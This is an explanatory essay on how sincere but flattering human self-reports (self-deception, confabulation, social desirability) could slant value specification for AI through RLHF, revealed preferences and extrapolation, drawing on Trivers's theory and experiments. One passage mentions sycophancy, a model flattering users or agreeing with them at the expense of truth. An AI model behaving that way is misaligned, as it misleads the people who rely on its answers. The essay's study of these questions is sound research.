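# Evolved self-deception as an obstacle to specifying human values for AI

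## How AI systems are told what people value, and why self-knowledge matters

Value specification is the task of giving an AI system a usable account of what people value. Developers do this with written rules, examples, or feedback on the system's behaviour, or by having the system infer what people want. Most of these methods rely on what people report about themselves, such as what they care about, which of two answers they prefer, and why they chose as they did. Some psychologists argue that such reports are sometimes sincere but wrong in ways that flatter the speaker. They call this self-deception, which means sincerely holding a false or slanted belief, often about oneself, because holding it serves some goal. If they are right, an AI system that relies on these reports could end up serving a flattering account of people's values instead of their actual values.

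Specifying human values would be hard even if nobody deceived themselves. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, reports that people struggle to put their preferences into explicit statements or numbers, and to imagine enough scenarios to cover every eventuality. Researchers add to the confusion by using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Someone who expresses a preference poorly may still have an accurate idea of it, in which case better questions would help. Such questions may not help if the person is mistaken about the preference, even if they describe it fluently and confidently.

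### Asking, watching and extrapolating

A hypothetical donor gives to a charity that works in poor countries. When anyone asks why, she sincerely says she wants to help the poor. She also gives more when other people can see the amount. She reads reviews before making even small purchases, but she has never opened the independent report on whether the charity's programmes work, which has been in her inbox for months.

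Helping the poor is her endorsed value, meaning what she sincerely says she cares about and wants to be guided by. A cynic would say she also wants people to think her generous. That would be a hidden motive, meaning a goal that shapes her behaviour but that she does not acknowledge even privately. The cynic could be wrong. An audience may only remind her of something she meant to do anyway, and she may avoid the report because bad news about the poor upsets her.

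Now suppose that she hands her giving over to an AI system. The system has three sources of information about what she values.

One way to find out what a person values is to ask her. Her answer, whether in words, ratings or comparisons, is a stated preference. Companies collect such answers on a large scale. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave by default, then updated its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends them to behave. In many cases the participants already agreed with the text. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has also revised the document since 2024 as it learned more about users' preferences and heard from the public.

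Developers also ask people for their preferences during training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people judge better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then show people alternative answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer good. The preferred answer may still be incorrect,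 because people only choose the best of the answers they are shown.

The system can also infer the donor's preferences from what she does. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences, and the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Everyday products collect cruder behavioural evidence. Lambert mentions how long a user stays on a page, whether they close the tab, and whether they ask a model the same question again. The donor's bank records would show that she gives more when the audience is larger. A system that assumed the records reflected what she values might publicise her donations and keep quiet about the unread report.

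An AI that infers a donor's values from her bank records might serve her badly, and hidden motives are only one reason. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, even when they are looking after their own interests. The donor may choose a charity because she wrongly thinks it works, and her bank records don't separate what she wants from what she believes.

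That leaves extrapolation, which means estimating what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. A modest form of it is already in use. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should look past a person's immediate request to their "final goals" and pick up standards that the person might not mention even if asked. It may let people rely on it in ways that they "would endorse on reflection", but it should avoid going too far in guessing what somebody "really" wants. For the donor, extrapolation means asking what she would do after reading the report. Nobody can observe that, so the system has to estimate it from what she says and does, plus some theory of how reflection would change her.

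### The argument in four premises

The case that self-deception is an obstacle to value specification runs as follows.

1. Sincere reports of values and motives often differ from what drives behaviour.
2. The difference is directional: it leans towards what makes the speaker look good.
3. Methods of value specification use such reports, either as input or as the judge of whether the system got things right.
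4. No other source of information corrects the reports without assumptions of its own.

So the values that developers specify will be slanted.

A few striking cases are not enough to support Premise 1. Everyone is sometimes wrong about themselves, so "often" has to mean often enough to matter for the values that people would want an AI system to act on. The experiments on misjudged motives and morals test this premise, as do the experiments on made-up reasons. In the experiments on made-up reasons, evidence that people frequently know why they chose deserves as much attention as evidence that they don't.

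The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because averaging reduces random error but not directional error, which leans the same way across people or occasions. Suppose 10,000 donors each estimate how much of their giving is really about helping the poor, on a scale from 0 to 100. If each estimate is off by about 20 points, up or down at random, the average will be off by only about 0.2 points. But if every donor also overstates the figure by 10 points, the average will be off by about 10, and asking a million donors won't change that.

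One working rule in the field conflicts with premise 2. Lambert writes that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while judgements by AI models are low-noise and high-bias. If the errors in human judgements were mostly noise, careful filtering and larger samples would solve much of the problem. But this is a rule of thumb for choosing between two kinds of training data, and it doesn't measure how well people know themselves. Lambert also lists biases that human judges can pass on to models, including sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth. The later sections on what counts as self-deception and why evolution might favour it discuss whether there is any reason to expect a systematic bias. The experiments on motives and morals bear on whether anyone has found one.

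Premise 3 covers less of modern training than it would have a few years ago, because RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For problems with checkable answers, such as many in mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly, without relying on anyone's self-knowledge. Developers also use AI models as judges. Lambert estimates that an AI judgement costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human comparison. But people often write the principles that the AI judge applies, and the judge learned from human text and human ratings, so a slant in people's accounts of themselves could probably still affect training indirectly. The sections on surveys and behaviour and on training AI on human judgements examine how large this effect is.

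The donor's bank records illustrate premise 4. Every entry is consistent with two readings. She may want to help the poor and give more than she means to when others are watching, or she may want esteem and give as little as she can when nobody is looking. To choose between these readings, the system needs an assumption about which of her actions were mistakes, and the records don't supply one. Extrapolation needs a similar assumption about which of her habits would survive reflection. Later sections examine inference from behaviour and extrapolation separately, since a good defence of the assumptions behind either one would weaken premise 4.

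Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how large the slant is, and a slant of one point in a hundred would have little practical importance. The word "slanted" is also disputed, because it assumes that the donor's report leaves out something that belongs in an account of her values. If a hidden wish for esteem is not one of her values, then "I want to help the poor" may be exactly what an AI system should act on, even if it explains her behaviour badly. Whether hidden motives count as values is a philosophical question that more experiments alone won't settle.

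### How the psychology came into it

The worry predates machine learning from human ratings. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about the dangers of delegating wishes to powerful machines and named "the consequences of self-deception" as one of them. Minsky held that our goals are themselves ambiguous, and that we excuse our ambivalence by thinking we know what we want and merely can't express it clearly enough.

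In 2009, members of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, debated how self-deception would affect a machine's attempt to infer a person's preferences. Wei Dai (2009), in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, asked whose preferences such a machine should extract if the unconscious part of a mind seeks status while the conscious part, which controls what the person says, sincerely denies it.

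Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (also published as *The singularity and machine ethics*) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very capable AI. The paper starts with a thought experiment in which an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a set of moral principles, and enforce them literally across the universe. Principles that sound reasonable go badly wrong. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever. One told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm took this as a sign that human values are complex and hard to specify, and they turned to experimental psychology for firmer evidence.

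Their first piece of evidence was an experiment that Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. The researchers showed participants two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the other photograph instead. Very few noticed, and the rest explained a choice they had not made. A participant could say "I like her smile" after picking a woman with a solemn face. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

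The next evidence came from split-brain patients, in whom the two halves of the brain no longer communicate directly. Experimenters flashed the command "walk" so that only a patient's right hemisphere received it. He got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. That answer came from his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech and had not seen the command.

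Both cases are confabulation, which is giving a made-up reason for a choice or belief without knowing that it is made up. They support premise 1 but give much weaker support to premise 2, since a man who praises the wrong woman's smile gains nothing by it and looks no better than if he had noticed the trick. Glancing at two strangers' faces also differs greatly from living by a set of values for decades, and the split-brain patient's condition is rare.

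For moral values, Muehlhauser and Helm relied on work suggesting that people who think they are reasoning from moral rules may often be rationalising an emotional reaction. They also cited findings that moral judgements shift with the smell of fresh bread, with a foul spray too faint to notice consciously, and with whether people feel clean. One of the three works cited for these effects, a 1994 article on pleasant fragrances, concerns task performance and helping, not moral judgements. A smell that sways people's judgements shows that they don't know all the causes of those judgements, but it is no evidence that they explain them in ways that flatter themselves.

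They concluded that "people don't seem to know their own desires and values", and that our knowledge of our own desires, like our knowledge of other people's, is "inferred and often wrong". They recommended extrapolation as a remedy, along the lines of philosophers' ideal-preference theories, which are based on what a person would want under better conditions. They left open which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from, and how far different people's values would converge.

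Muehlhauser and Helm's most concrete suggestion, which bears directly on premise 4, is to use neuroscience to estimate a person's utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Earlier researchers had found a way to estimate it from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random slips. But the brain seems to have a deliberate, goal-directed system for valuing things alongside cruder ones that repeat whatever worked before. Perhaps the deliberate system holds something like a consistent utility function, and the cruder systems sometimes overrule it.

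This would be real progress if it worked. But it still assumes that the deliberate system is the one to trust, because people would endorse its valuations if they understood their own brains. The donor example casts doubt on that assumption. Leaving the report unopened may not be a blind habit, and if her deliberate planning assumes that the charity works, an accurate reading of the deliberate system would copy that mistake along with her values.

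The AI researcher Bill Hibbard thought this worry was overdone. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he called a different paper, by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "overly pessimistic" about machines learning human values. He argued that people are good at learning what others value when they stay close to them for a long time, so machines much more intelligent than people should manage it too. He has a point, since the donor's husband may know that she likes an audience. But the husband works this out using a lifetime of assumptions about how people behave and why, and he would still have to decide whether to plan her giving around it.

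## What counts as self-deception and what does not

When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and tries to make the victim believe something else. It is hard to see how anyone could do this to herself. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, divides this difficulty into two puzzles. The static puzzle is about the self-deceiver's state of mind. A woman who deceives herself about her husband's affair would have to believe both that he is faithful and that he isn't. The dynamic puzzle is about the process. A trick rarely works on someone who knows what the trickster is doing, and in self-deception the trickster and the victim are the same person.

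A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Most have looked for a way to separate the deceiver from the deceived, and sometimes the passage of time is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and plants false diary entries, knowing she will probably forget doing so. When investigators arrive a year later, she relies on the false evidence and sincerely believes she is innocent.

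Most self-deception seems quicker than that, so other philosophers divide the mind. In Donald Davidson's version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, someone can believe both a claim and its opposite as long as she never combines them into one contradictory thought. This division does not require a second agent inside the head.

### Two beliefs or one biased belief

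In *Self-deception*, the psychologists Gur and Sackeim (1979) gave criteria for self-deception that they could test. On their criteria, a self-deceived person holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware. They played recorded voices to 60 students and asked whose they were. Some students failed to recognise their own voice, yet their skin showed the electrical response that usually goes with recognising it. In a second experiment, also with 60 students, the researchers gave each student an experience of success or failure before the voice test. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voice, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's. This fits the idea that people avoid themselves when they feel bad about themselves.

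Mele doubts that a skin response amounts to a belief. The body may react to a familiar voice before the person has recognised it, even unconsciously. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the response may only show that a voice is familiar. *Voice recognition and self-deception*, a 1985 reply by critics of the experiments, likewise argued that the data can be explained without self-deception. In a commentary printed with Mele's article, Sackeim and Gur answered that if only self-reports count as evidence of belief, no experiment could detect an unconscious belief. They also asked how a person could know to stop thinking about a threatening fact unless she had recognised, at some level, that it was threatening.

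Mele's own account does not require the person to intend to deceive herself or ever to have believed the truth. He gives four conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception: (1) she acquires a false belief; (2) she handles the relevant evidence in a biased way because of something she wants; (3) this biased handling causes the belief, and not through a freak chain of events; and (4) the evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better.

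The desire can work through ordinary habits of thought that have nothing to do with motives. People notice vivid facts more than dull ones, and they look for confirmation of the idea they are testing. A desire can influence which idea they test and which facts seem vivid. One of Mele's examples is a scholar who decides that the referees who rejected his paper misunderstood it. A few weeks later, he rereads their comments in a calmer mood and sees that they were right.

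Mele also draws on an experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine causes a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. When the reported danger was modest, the gap among the women disappeared. This is good evidence that motives can bias belief, but it doesn't suggest that the women first believed the article and then hid that belief from themselves.

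Critics of Mele's account object that the self-deceived often behave as if they know the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. She ignores an email from her teacher headed "your class performance" and dreads opening it. Mele answers that a suspicion would explain this behavior. Ellen can believe she is doing well and still think there is a fair chance she isn't. In *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele, 2012), he amended his conditions, adding that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she mistakes her biased reasoning for careful reasoning.

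A harder case for Mele is an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky. Participants held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some of them that exercise raises cold tolerance in people with healthy hearts, and told others that it lowers it. After a minute on an exercise bike, most participants' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to change it. Mele thinks that the wish for a healthy heart made them try and also made them believe they weren't trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that this is a lot to attribute to a mere bias. Whatever shifted the participants' tolerance had to register both the natural level and the faked one, and it manufactured evidence as well as misreading it.

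They propose three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person does and says, stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief is what she feels to be true afterwards. Because she can't inspect her deep beliefs directly, she treats her own words and actions as evidence about herself, which gives her a reason to produce flattering evidence. In their model, she chooses the action with the highest total:

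total utility = outcome utility + λ × diagnostic utility

Outcome utility is the value to her of the action's results, diagnostic utility is the value to her of learning something good about herself from it, and λ is the weight she gives to diagnostic utility.

In a test of the model, 85 people classified written signs as male or female. Later, they guessed the sex of each sign before seeing it, then classified it again. A blind guess carries no information, so it shouldn't affect the classification. But when participants could win a $40 bonus for good guesses, they changed their original classification to match their guess on 23.4% of trials, and changed it to contradict their guess on only 8.6%. When the $40 bonus was for correct classification instead, the figures were 18.3% and 11.7%. In individual tests, 73% of the first group and 53% of the second showed a significant lean towards their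 own guesses.

Some of this lean may be unmotivated, since having just thought "male" could make a sign look male. The difference between the two bonuses is better evidence for self-deception. Everyone could win one bonus or the other, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reward for accuracy helped compared with no reward, but participants still made many errors despite it. Participants with a moderate lean also became more confident after "confirming" their guesses, while those with the strongest lean did not, perhaps because they no longer quite believed themselves.

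Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, offer another explanation of how one mind can be both deceiver and deceived. They think people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, and they point to separations that psychologists already study, between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes. On their view, a fact can remain in someone's mind without entering her conscious account of herself. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, similarly insists that an inaccurate picture of the world is self-deception only if the mind also holds an accurate one.

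If people store an accurate version of their motives, a clever enough method for specifying values might find it. If Mele is right, there may be no such version, and the remedy would be to give people better evidence and help them weigh it fairly. The evidence for motivated bias is much stronger than the evidence for a second, hidden belief, so developers shouldn't count on finding an accurate version. For their purposes, a belief biased in this way can count as self-deception whether or not the person also holds the true one.

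### Is there a self to deceive?

Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, rejects both "self" and "deception". He accepts that false beliefs can help a person deal with others, but he sees the mind as a collection of parts with different jobs and doubts that there is a "self" to be deceived. If the parts that produce speech use a flattering picture while other parts use an accurate one, no part need have tricked another. Fridland (2011) makes a related point about "deception". Someone who has successfully deceived herself tells other people something untrue, but she isn't deceiving them, because she believes it.

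One reply is that "deceived" often just means "mistaken". Mele's example, "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", doesn't imply that anybody set out to fool the speaker. Another reply is that a mind made of parts can still contain something very like deception. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model one part that chooses actions and another that judges them, and their equations would equally well describe two people, one trying to mislead the other.

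Kurzban may well be right about how the mind is built, but someone designing a survey or a training procedure faces the same slant in the answer whichever part of the mind produced it. His objection matters more for deciding which part, if any, holds the person's real preference.

### Errors that look like self-deception

Unlike liars, self-deceived people do not know that what they say is false. Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can include both lies and self-deception because it describes the answers and not the state of mind behind them. Psychologists use questionnaires to separate a tendency to impress other people from a tendency to flatter oneself.

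*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance, Gino and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that used both kinds of questionnaire. Some of the 71 participants took a general-knowledge test with the answers printed at the bottom. They scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 4.51 for those without the answers. They then looked over a second test, saw that it had no answers, and predicted they would score 6.28, but they scored 4.94. The other group predicted 5.46 and scored 5.00. Overprediction in the first group correlated with the tendency to flatter oneself, but not significantly with the tendency to impress others. In an earlier, similar experiment, people overpredicted even when doing so cost them money.

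This looks like self-deception, but a simpler explanation is possible. A recent score of eight may raise anyone's next estimate, vain or not. Journals have also since retracted other papers by two of the authors, so the result shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

Mele (2006) points out in *Self-Deception and Delusions* that a false belief isn't enough for self-deception, or every innocent mistake would count. Some beliefs are false because the person lacks a fact, and others because of biases unrelated to what the person wants to believe. For example, people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* reports an experiment in which a bonus of up to 12 euros for correct answers did not change this tendency. Such errors go in a consistent direction even though no motive causes them.

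People can have a flattering view of themselves without self-deception. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves above average. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that people may give extra weight to the criteria they do well on, and that in some circumstances even a perfectly rational person could reach such a conclusion. Self-deception can also be unflattering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a jealous husband who becomes convinced, on scant evidence, that his wife is having an affair. He doesn't want it to be true, but wrongly trusting her might seem to him the worse mistake.

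Confabulation, such as praising the smile of a woman one didn't choose, needs no motive, although a self-deceived person may well confabulate when someone asks for her reasons. Weakness of will need not involve a mistaken report, because the person knows what she thinks best but does something else. *Hypocrisy*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki by Ruby and Multicore, defines the word formally as claiming motives or standards that one doesn't have, and informally as failing to live up to one's stated standards, sincere or not. A sincere person who falls short may just be weak-willed.

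Finally, people form some preferences only when someone asks. Suppose a survey asks the donor how to divide her money between vaccines and schools, and she has never considered the question. Her answer can be sincere even if it depends heavily on the wording, and it doesn't misreport an earlier preference, because she had none.

### A drinker, a patient and a donor

A man tells his doctor that he wants to stop drinking, and drinks that evening. If he only said it to end the conversation, he lied. If he does want to stop and regrets every glass, he is weak-willed but his report is accurate, and an AI system that inferred his values from how much he drinks would get them wrong. If he has no real intention of stopping but sincerely thinks he does, because saying so lets him see himself as a man about to change, he is deceiving himself.

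Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tell a similar story about a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work. She announced over sherry that she would finish within the year, a friend laughed and said she never would, and she threw her drink in his face. She may have convinced herself, or she may have known she was unlikely to finish and resented hearing it. The drinker's anger would be just as ambiguous. We might learn more by offering him a place at a clinic, since a weak-willed man has reason to welcome help, but he might still refuse out of fear.

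A patient is tested for a serious illness but never collects the result. If she says "I'd rather not know", she isn't deceiving herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Holton calls this wilful ignorance, because she is avoiding evidence but isn't mistaken about herself. If she says she has been too busy, while finding time for everything else, she is probably deceiving herself about her reason. If the test found no illness, her belief that she is healthy is true, so on Mele's conditions she isn't deceived about her health, however badly she handled the evidence.

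The donor from the first section, who gives more when people are watching, may resemble a law student whom Mele invents. The student chose law to win her parents' love, but no part of her believes this, and she thinks she simply wants to be a lawyer. A wish for esteem could likewise affect the donor's giving without her knowing it. That would be a hidden motive, but not yet self-deception, because she may never have seen the pattern in her bank records. It becomes self-deception if her wish to think well of herself keeps her from seeing it. She might look at the records and say she had never noticed the pattern, which would suggest ignorance. If she disputed every entry, self-deception would be more likely, though she could also be right.

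The unopened report on her charity is another possible sign of self-deception. She has no evidence yet that the programmes fail, so she doesn't meet Mele's fourth condition. But he doesn't think that condition is necessary, because people can protect a false belief by choosing which evidence to gather. If the programmes work, she isn't deceived about them, so the judgment depends on facts that an observer lacks. *Real ascriptions of self-deception are fallible moral judgments* (1997) warns that calling someone self-deceived takes large inferences and may often be a mistake. An AI system would have the same difficulty judging whether someone is self-deceived.

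### What honesty incentives can fix

Rewards for honesty work best on people who know the truth and are hiding it. They may also make people think harder, but that doesn't always help. *Reducing cheap talk?* describes a review of 131 experiments, which found that incentives were less likely to improve judgements and choices than to improve performance on memory or detection tasks. Paying for accuracy can also introduce a bias, because people may report what they think whoever checks the answers believes. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* describes an experiment that included an unpaid appeal for accuracy partly to rule this out.

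Values are also a problem because there is no known correct answer to check the donor's stated values against. In practice, an incentive for honesty about values often means making it safe to be candid, for example through anonymity. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about what is likely, and there is little direct evidence for several rows.

| Phenomenon | Is the report sincere? | Is the error directional? | Would incentives for honesty remove it? |
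|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | Yes | Yes, usually in a flattering direction | Probably not, though they may reduce it |
| Lying | No | Usually, towards the liar's interests | Often, if candour is safe or someone can check |
| Social desirability | Sometimes | Yes, towards what looks good | Only the deliberate part |
| Plain ignorance | Yes | Only if people lack the same facts | No, but information might |
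| Unmotivated bias | Yes | Often | Usually not |
| Confabulation | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably not |
| Weakness of will | Yes | The report may contain no error | There may be nothing to remove |
| Hypocrisy | Sometimes | Yes, if the person claims standards they lack | Only deliberate pretence |
| Preference formed when asked | Yes | It may lean with the wording | No, as there was no earlier preference to reveal |

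## Why evolution might favour self-deception

False beliefs usually harm the people who hold them. A man who overrates his strength will start fights that he loses, and natural selection should work against such mistakes. If people often deceive themselves anyway, self-deception either helps them or is a side effect of something else that does. The biologist Robert Trivers thought it helps them, because people who deceive themselves are better at deceiving others. His theory matters for premise 2 of the argument in the first section because it predicts the direction of people's errors about themselves.

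### Trivers's theory

Trivers stated the idea in one sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Pinker thinks the sentence may have the "highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences". It condenses a five-step argument.

1. Deceiving others often pays. An animal that seems stronger than it is may win food without a fight.
2. The victims lose by it, so natural selection favours individuals who are good at spotting deceit.
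3. Someone who knows she is lying may give herself away, for example by looking nervous.
4. Someone who believes what she says has nothing to hide, so she gives fewer signs.
5. Natural selection therefore favours some self-deception, as long as the gain from convincing others exceeds the cost of being wrong.

Trivers expected this process to make "some facts and motives unconscious". If he was right about motives, the motives people can't report in a survey will tend to be those they have most reason to hide from others.

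In 2011, von Hippel and Trivers added two more advantages. Lying takes mental effort because a liar has to remember both the truth and her story, while a sincere speaker has only one version to remember. People may also punish a sincere speaker less if the truth comes out. Von Hippel and Trivers also extended the theory from particular lies to people's general opinion of themselves. On their account, someone who overrates herself displays more confidence than she has earned, and this brings her social advantages.

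Some of these advantages overlap. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) note in *Strategically delusional* that mental effort can give a liar away, for example by making her slower to produce arguments, so saving effort and avoiding detection are partly the same benefit. They also describe a mathematical model by Heifetz and colleagues in which there is no reason to expect evolution to produce accurate beliefs once an individual's beliefs can influence how others see that individual. The model makes the theory credible, but whether self-deception is an advantage in practice depends on how large its benefits and harms are.

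### When self-deception pays

The following calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A man claims to be a better hunter than he is. If others believe him, he gains B, and if they catch him out, he loses C. They catch him with probability p1 if he knows he is lying, and with probability p2 if he believes his own claim. Believing it also costs him D, because he sometimes acts on the belief, for instance by chasing animals that he has no hope of killing. On average, he can expect:

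knowing lie: (1 − p1)B − p1C

self-deception: (1 − p2)B − p2C − D

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that self-deception pays better than lying when

(p1 − p2)(B + C) > D

A deceiver gains B if the deception succeeds and loses C if it is detected, so getting caught leaves the deceiver worse off by B + C. Self-deception lowers the probability of getting caught from p1 to p2, which raises the deceiver's expected payoff by (p1 − p2)(B + C).

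Let B be 10, C be 20 and D be 4. If believing his own boast cuts the hunter's chance of getting caught from 0.3 to 0.1, he gains 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6, which is more than the 4 he loses by believing it. If it cuts his chance only to 0.25, he gains 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and he would do better to lie knowingly. Believing the boast breaks even when it cuts his chance of getting caught by 4/30, or about 0.13.

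Suppose that people punish a sincere boaster half as hard, so that he loses 10 instead of 20 if caught. With a 0.25 chance of getting caught, he saves another 2.5 on average. Together with the 1.5 he gains from better concealment, this equals what he loses by holding a false belief. Self-deception could therefore benefit him even if it hides very little, provided that other people punish sincere boasters less.

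The formula compares self-deception with lying but omits the honest option of staying quiet, which has a payoff of 0 for the hunter. If his chance of getting caught were 0.5 as a liar and 0.3 as a believer, self-deception would have a better payoff than lying (−3 against −5), but staying quiet would be better than either.

D also depends on what the belief is about. A hunter who is wrong about the thickness of river ice may drown. The donor from the first section may lose almost nothing by being wrong about why she gives, since the charity gets her money either way. On this reasoning, we would expect people to deceive themselves more readily about their motives than about ice. D would also fall if the accurate belief came back once the audience had gone.

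### Paying people to persuade

The theory is hard to test by asking people how confident they are, because someone who wants to impress others may claim confidence they don't feel. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, avoided this problem by paying people to report their private beliefs accurately.

In a laboratory in Munich, 288 participants spent ten minutes on an intelligence test of 15 visual puzzles. The experimenters divided them into anonymous groups of four. They told half of the participants, the "contestants", that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had scored among the top two in their group. The other half knew nothing about this opportunity. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two.

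The experimenters offered a €3 prize to reward accuracy. For each of several probabilities, participants chose between betting on their own test performance and taking a lottery with that probability of winning. The computer then picked one of the probabilities at random and gave them the option they had chosen for it. Anyone who exaggerated would sometimes bet on herself when the lottery offered better odds, so honest answers gave the best chance of winning. The instructions also stressed that no other participant would see the answers.

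Contestants, who expected an interview, put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the other participants. Both groups were overconfident, since only half of the participants could be in the top two and the correct average was therefore 50%. The prospect of an interview increased overconfidence by about half, from 7.8 to 12.0 percentage points.

The result only just passed the usual statistical test (P = 0.049), so if the interviews made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. It would not have passed without one person in the comparison group, who estimated a 5% chance of being in the top two. That estimate was realistic, so there is no good reason to leave the person out, but a finding that depends on one participant in 288 is fragile. The researchers then ran a follow-up with 400 people, in which the averages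 were 60.8% and 54.4% (P = 0.006), and chance is a poor explanation for both results together.

The follow-up also looked at why confidence rose. According to Schwardmann and van der Weele, the effect was stronger among participants who thought confidence helps in an interview, as Trivers would expect. They found no evidence that participants were trying to feel less guilty about lying, enjoy a hopeful thought, or look consistent to the experimenters. This part of the evidence is weaker because it compares people who already differed in their beliefs about confidence.

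The second half of the main experiment tested whether confidence persuades. Confident people may also be more able or more charming, so the experiment had to vary confidence separately from those traits. The computer gave each contestant a hint about the test result by drawing a ball from one of two virtual urns. The urn for contestants in the top two held 15 black balls and five red, and the urn for the rest held five black and 15 red. On average, a quarter of contestants would therefore get a misleading hint, which raised or lowered their confidence for reasons unrelated to their ability or charm.

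The participants who had not known about the interviews now acted as employers, and could win €10 for judging the contestants accurately. Each contestant met four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two. The employer then had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language.

Employers rated contestants who had drawn a black ball 5.7 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than equally successful contestants who had drawn a red one. That works out to an increase of about 0.32 points for each extra percentage point of private confidence. Some of this came from the number that contestants said aloud, but among contestants who said the same number, an extra percentage point of private confidence still added about 0.29 points. That second estimate comes closest to testing Trivers's idea, because it compares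 people who make the same claim but believe it to different degrees. It is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.03 and 0.55.

The benefit was small. The prospect of an interview raised private confidence by four to six points. At 0.32 rating points per point of confidence, that would improve a contestant's rating by only one or two points. Confidence might have a larger effect in longer conversations, or listeners might have more chance to notice that it is unjustified.

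In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies. In those sessions, private confidence brought no benefit, and employers seemed to recognise real ability instead. But by chance, very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, so the researchers couldn't separate confidence from ability. The contestants also didn't know about the tutorial, so the experiment couldn't test whether people deceive themselves more when they expect a listener who is good at catching lies, which is one of the theory's most distinctive predictions.

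### Persuading in writing

Soldà and colleagues, who include von Hippel, used essays instead of interviews. They recruited 600 Americans online to answer 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, before estimating their own scores. The other half estimated their scores first and then wrote the essay. Nobody knew what the second task would be until they had finished the first. Participants earned money for convincing reviewers and for estimating accurately, so essay-writers who had only been bluffing had good reason to estimate their scores honestly.

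They didn't drop it completely. Participants who wrote the essay first guessed that they had 23.2 answers right, against 22.5 for those who estimated first, although the two groups' actual scores were almost equal (23.8 and 23.9). Both groups slightly underrated their scores, and writing the essay first made participants underrate theirs less. Both groups overrated themselves relative to others. The essay-first group thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, and the estimate-first group thought they had beaten 70%.

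Before their first task, some online participants could check their answers to ten questions of their choice. Of the answers checked by those about to write an essay, 80% were correct, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their scores. The gap arose because participants who wanted an accurate estimate looked for their mistakes, while the essay-writers checked a fair sample of their answers. In a laboratory repeat with 100 Australian students, however, the essay-writers did look for good news. The answers they checked were correct about 12 percentage points more often than their answers as a whole.

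One of the researchers' predictions was that the freedom to choose feedback would widen the difference in confidence between the two groups, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

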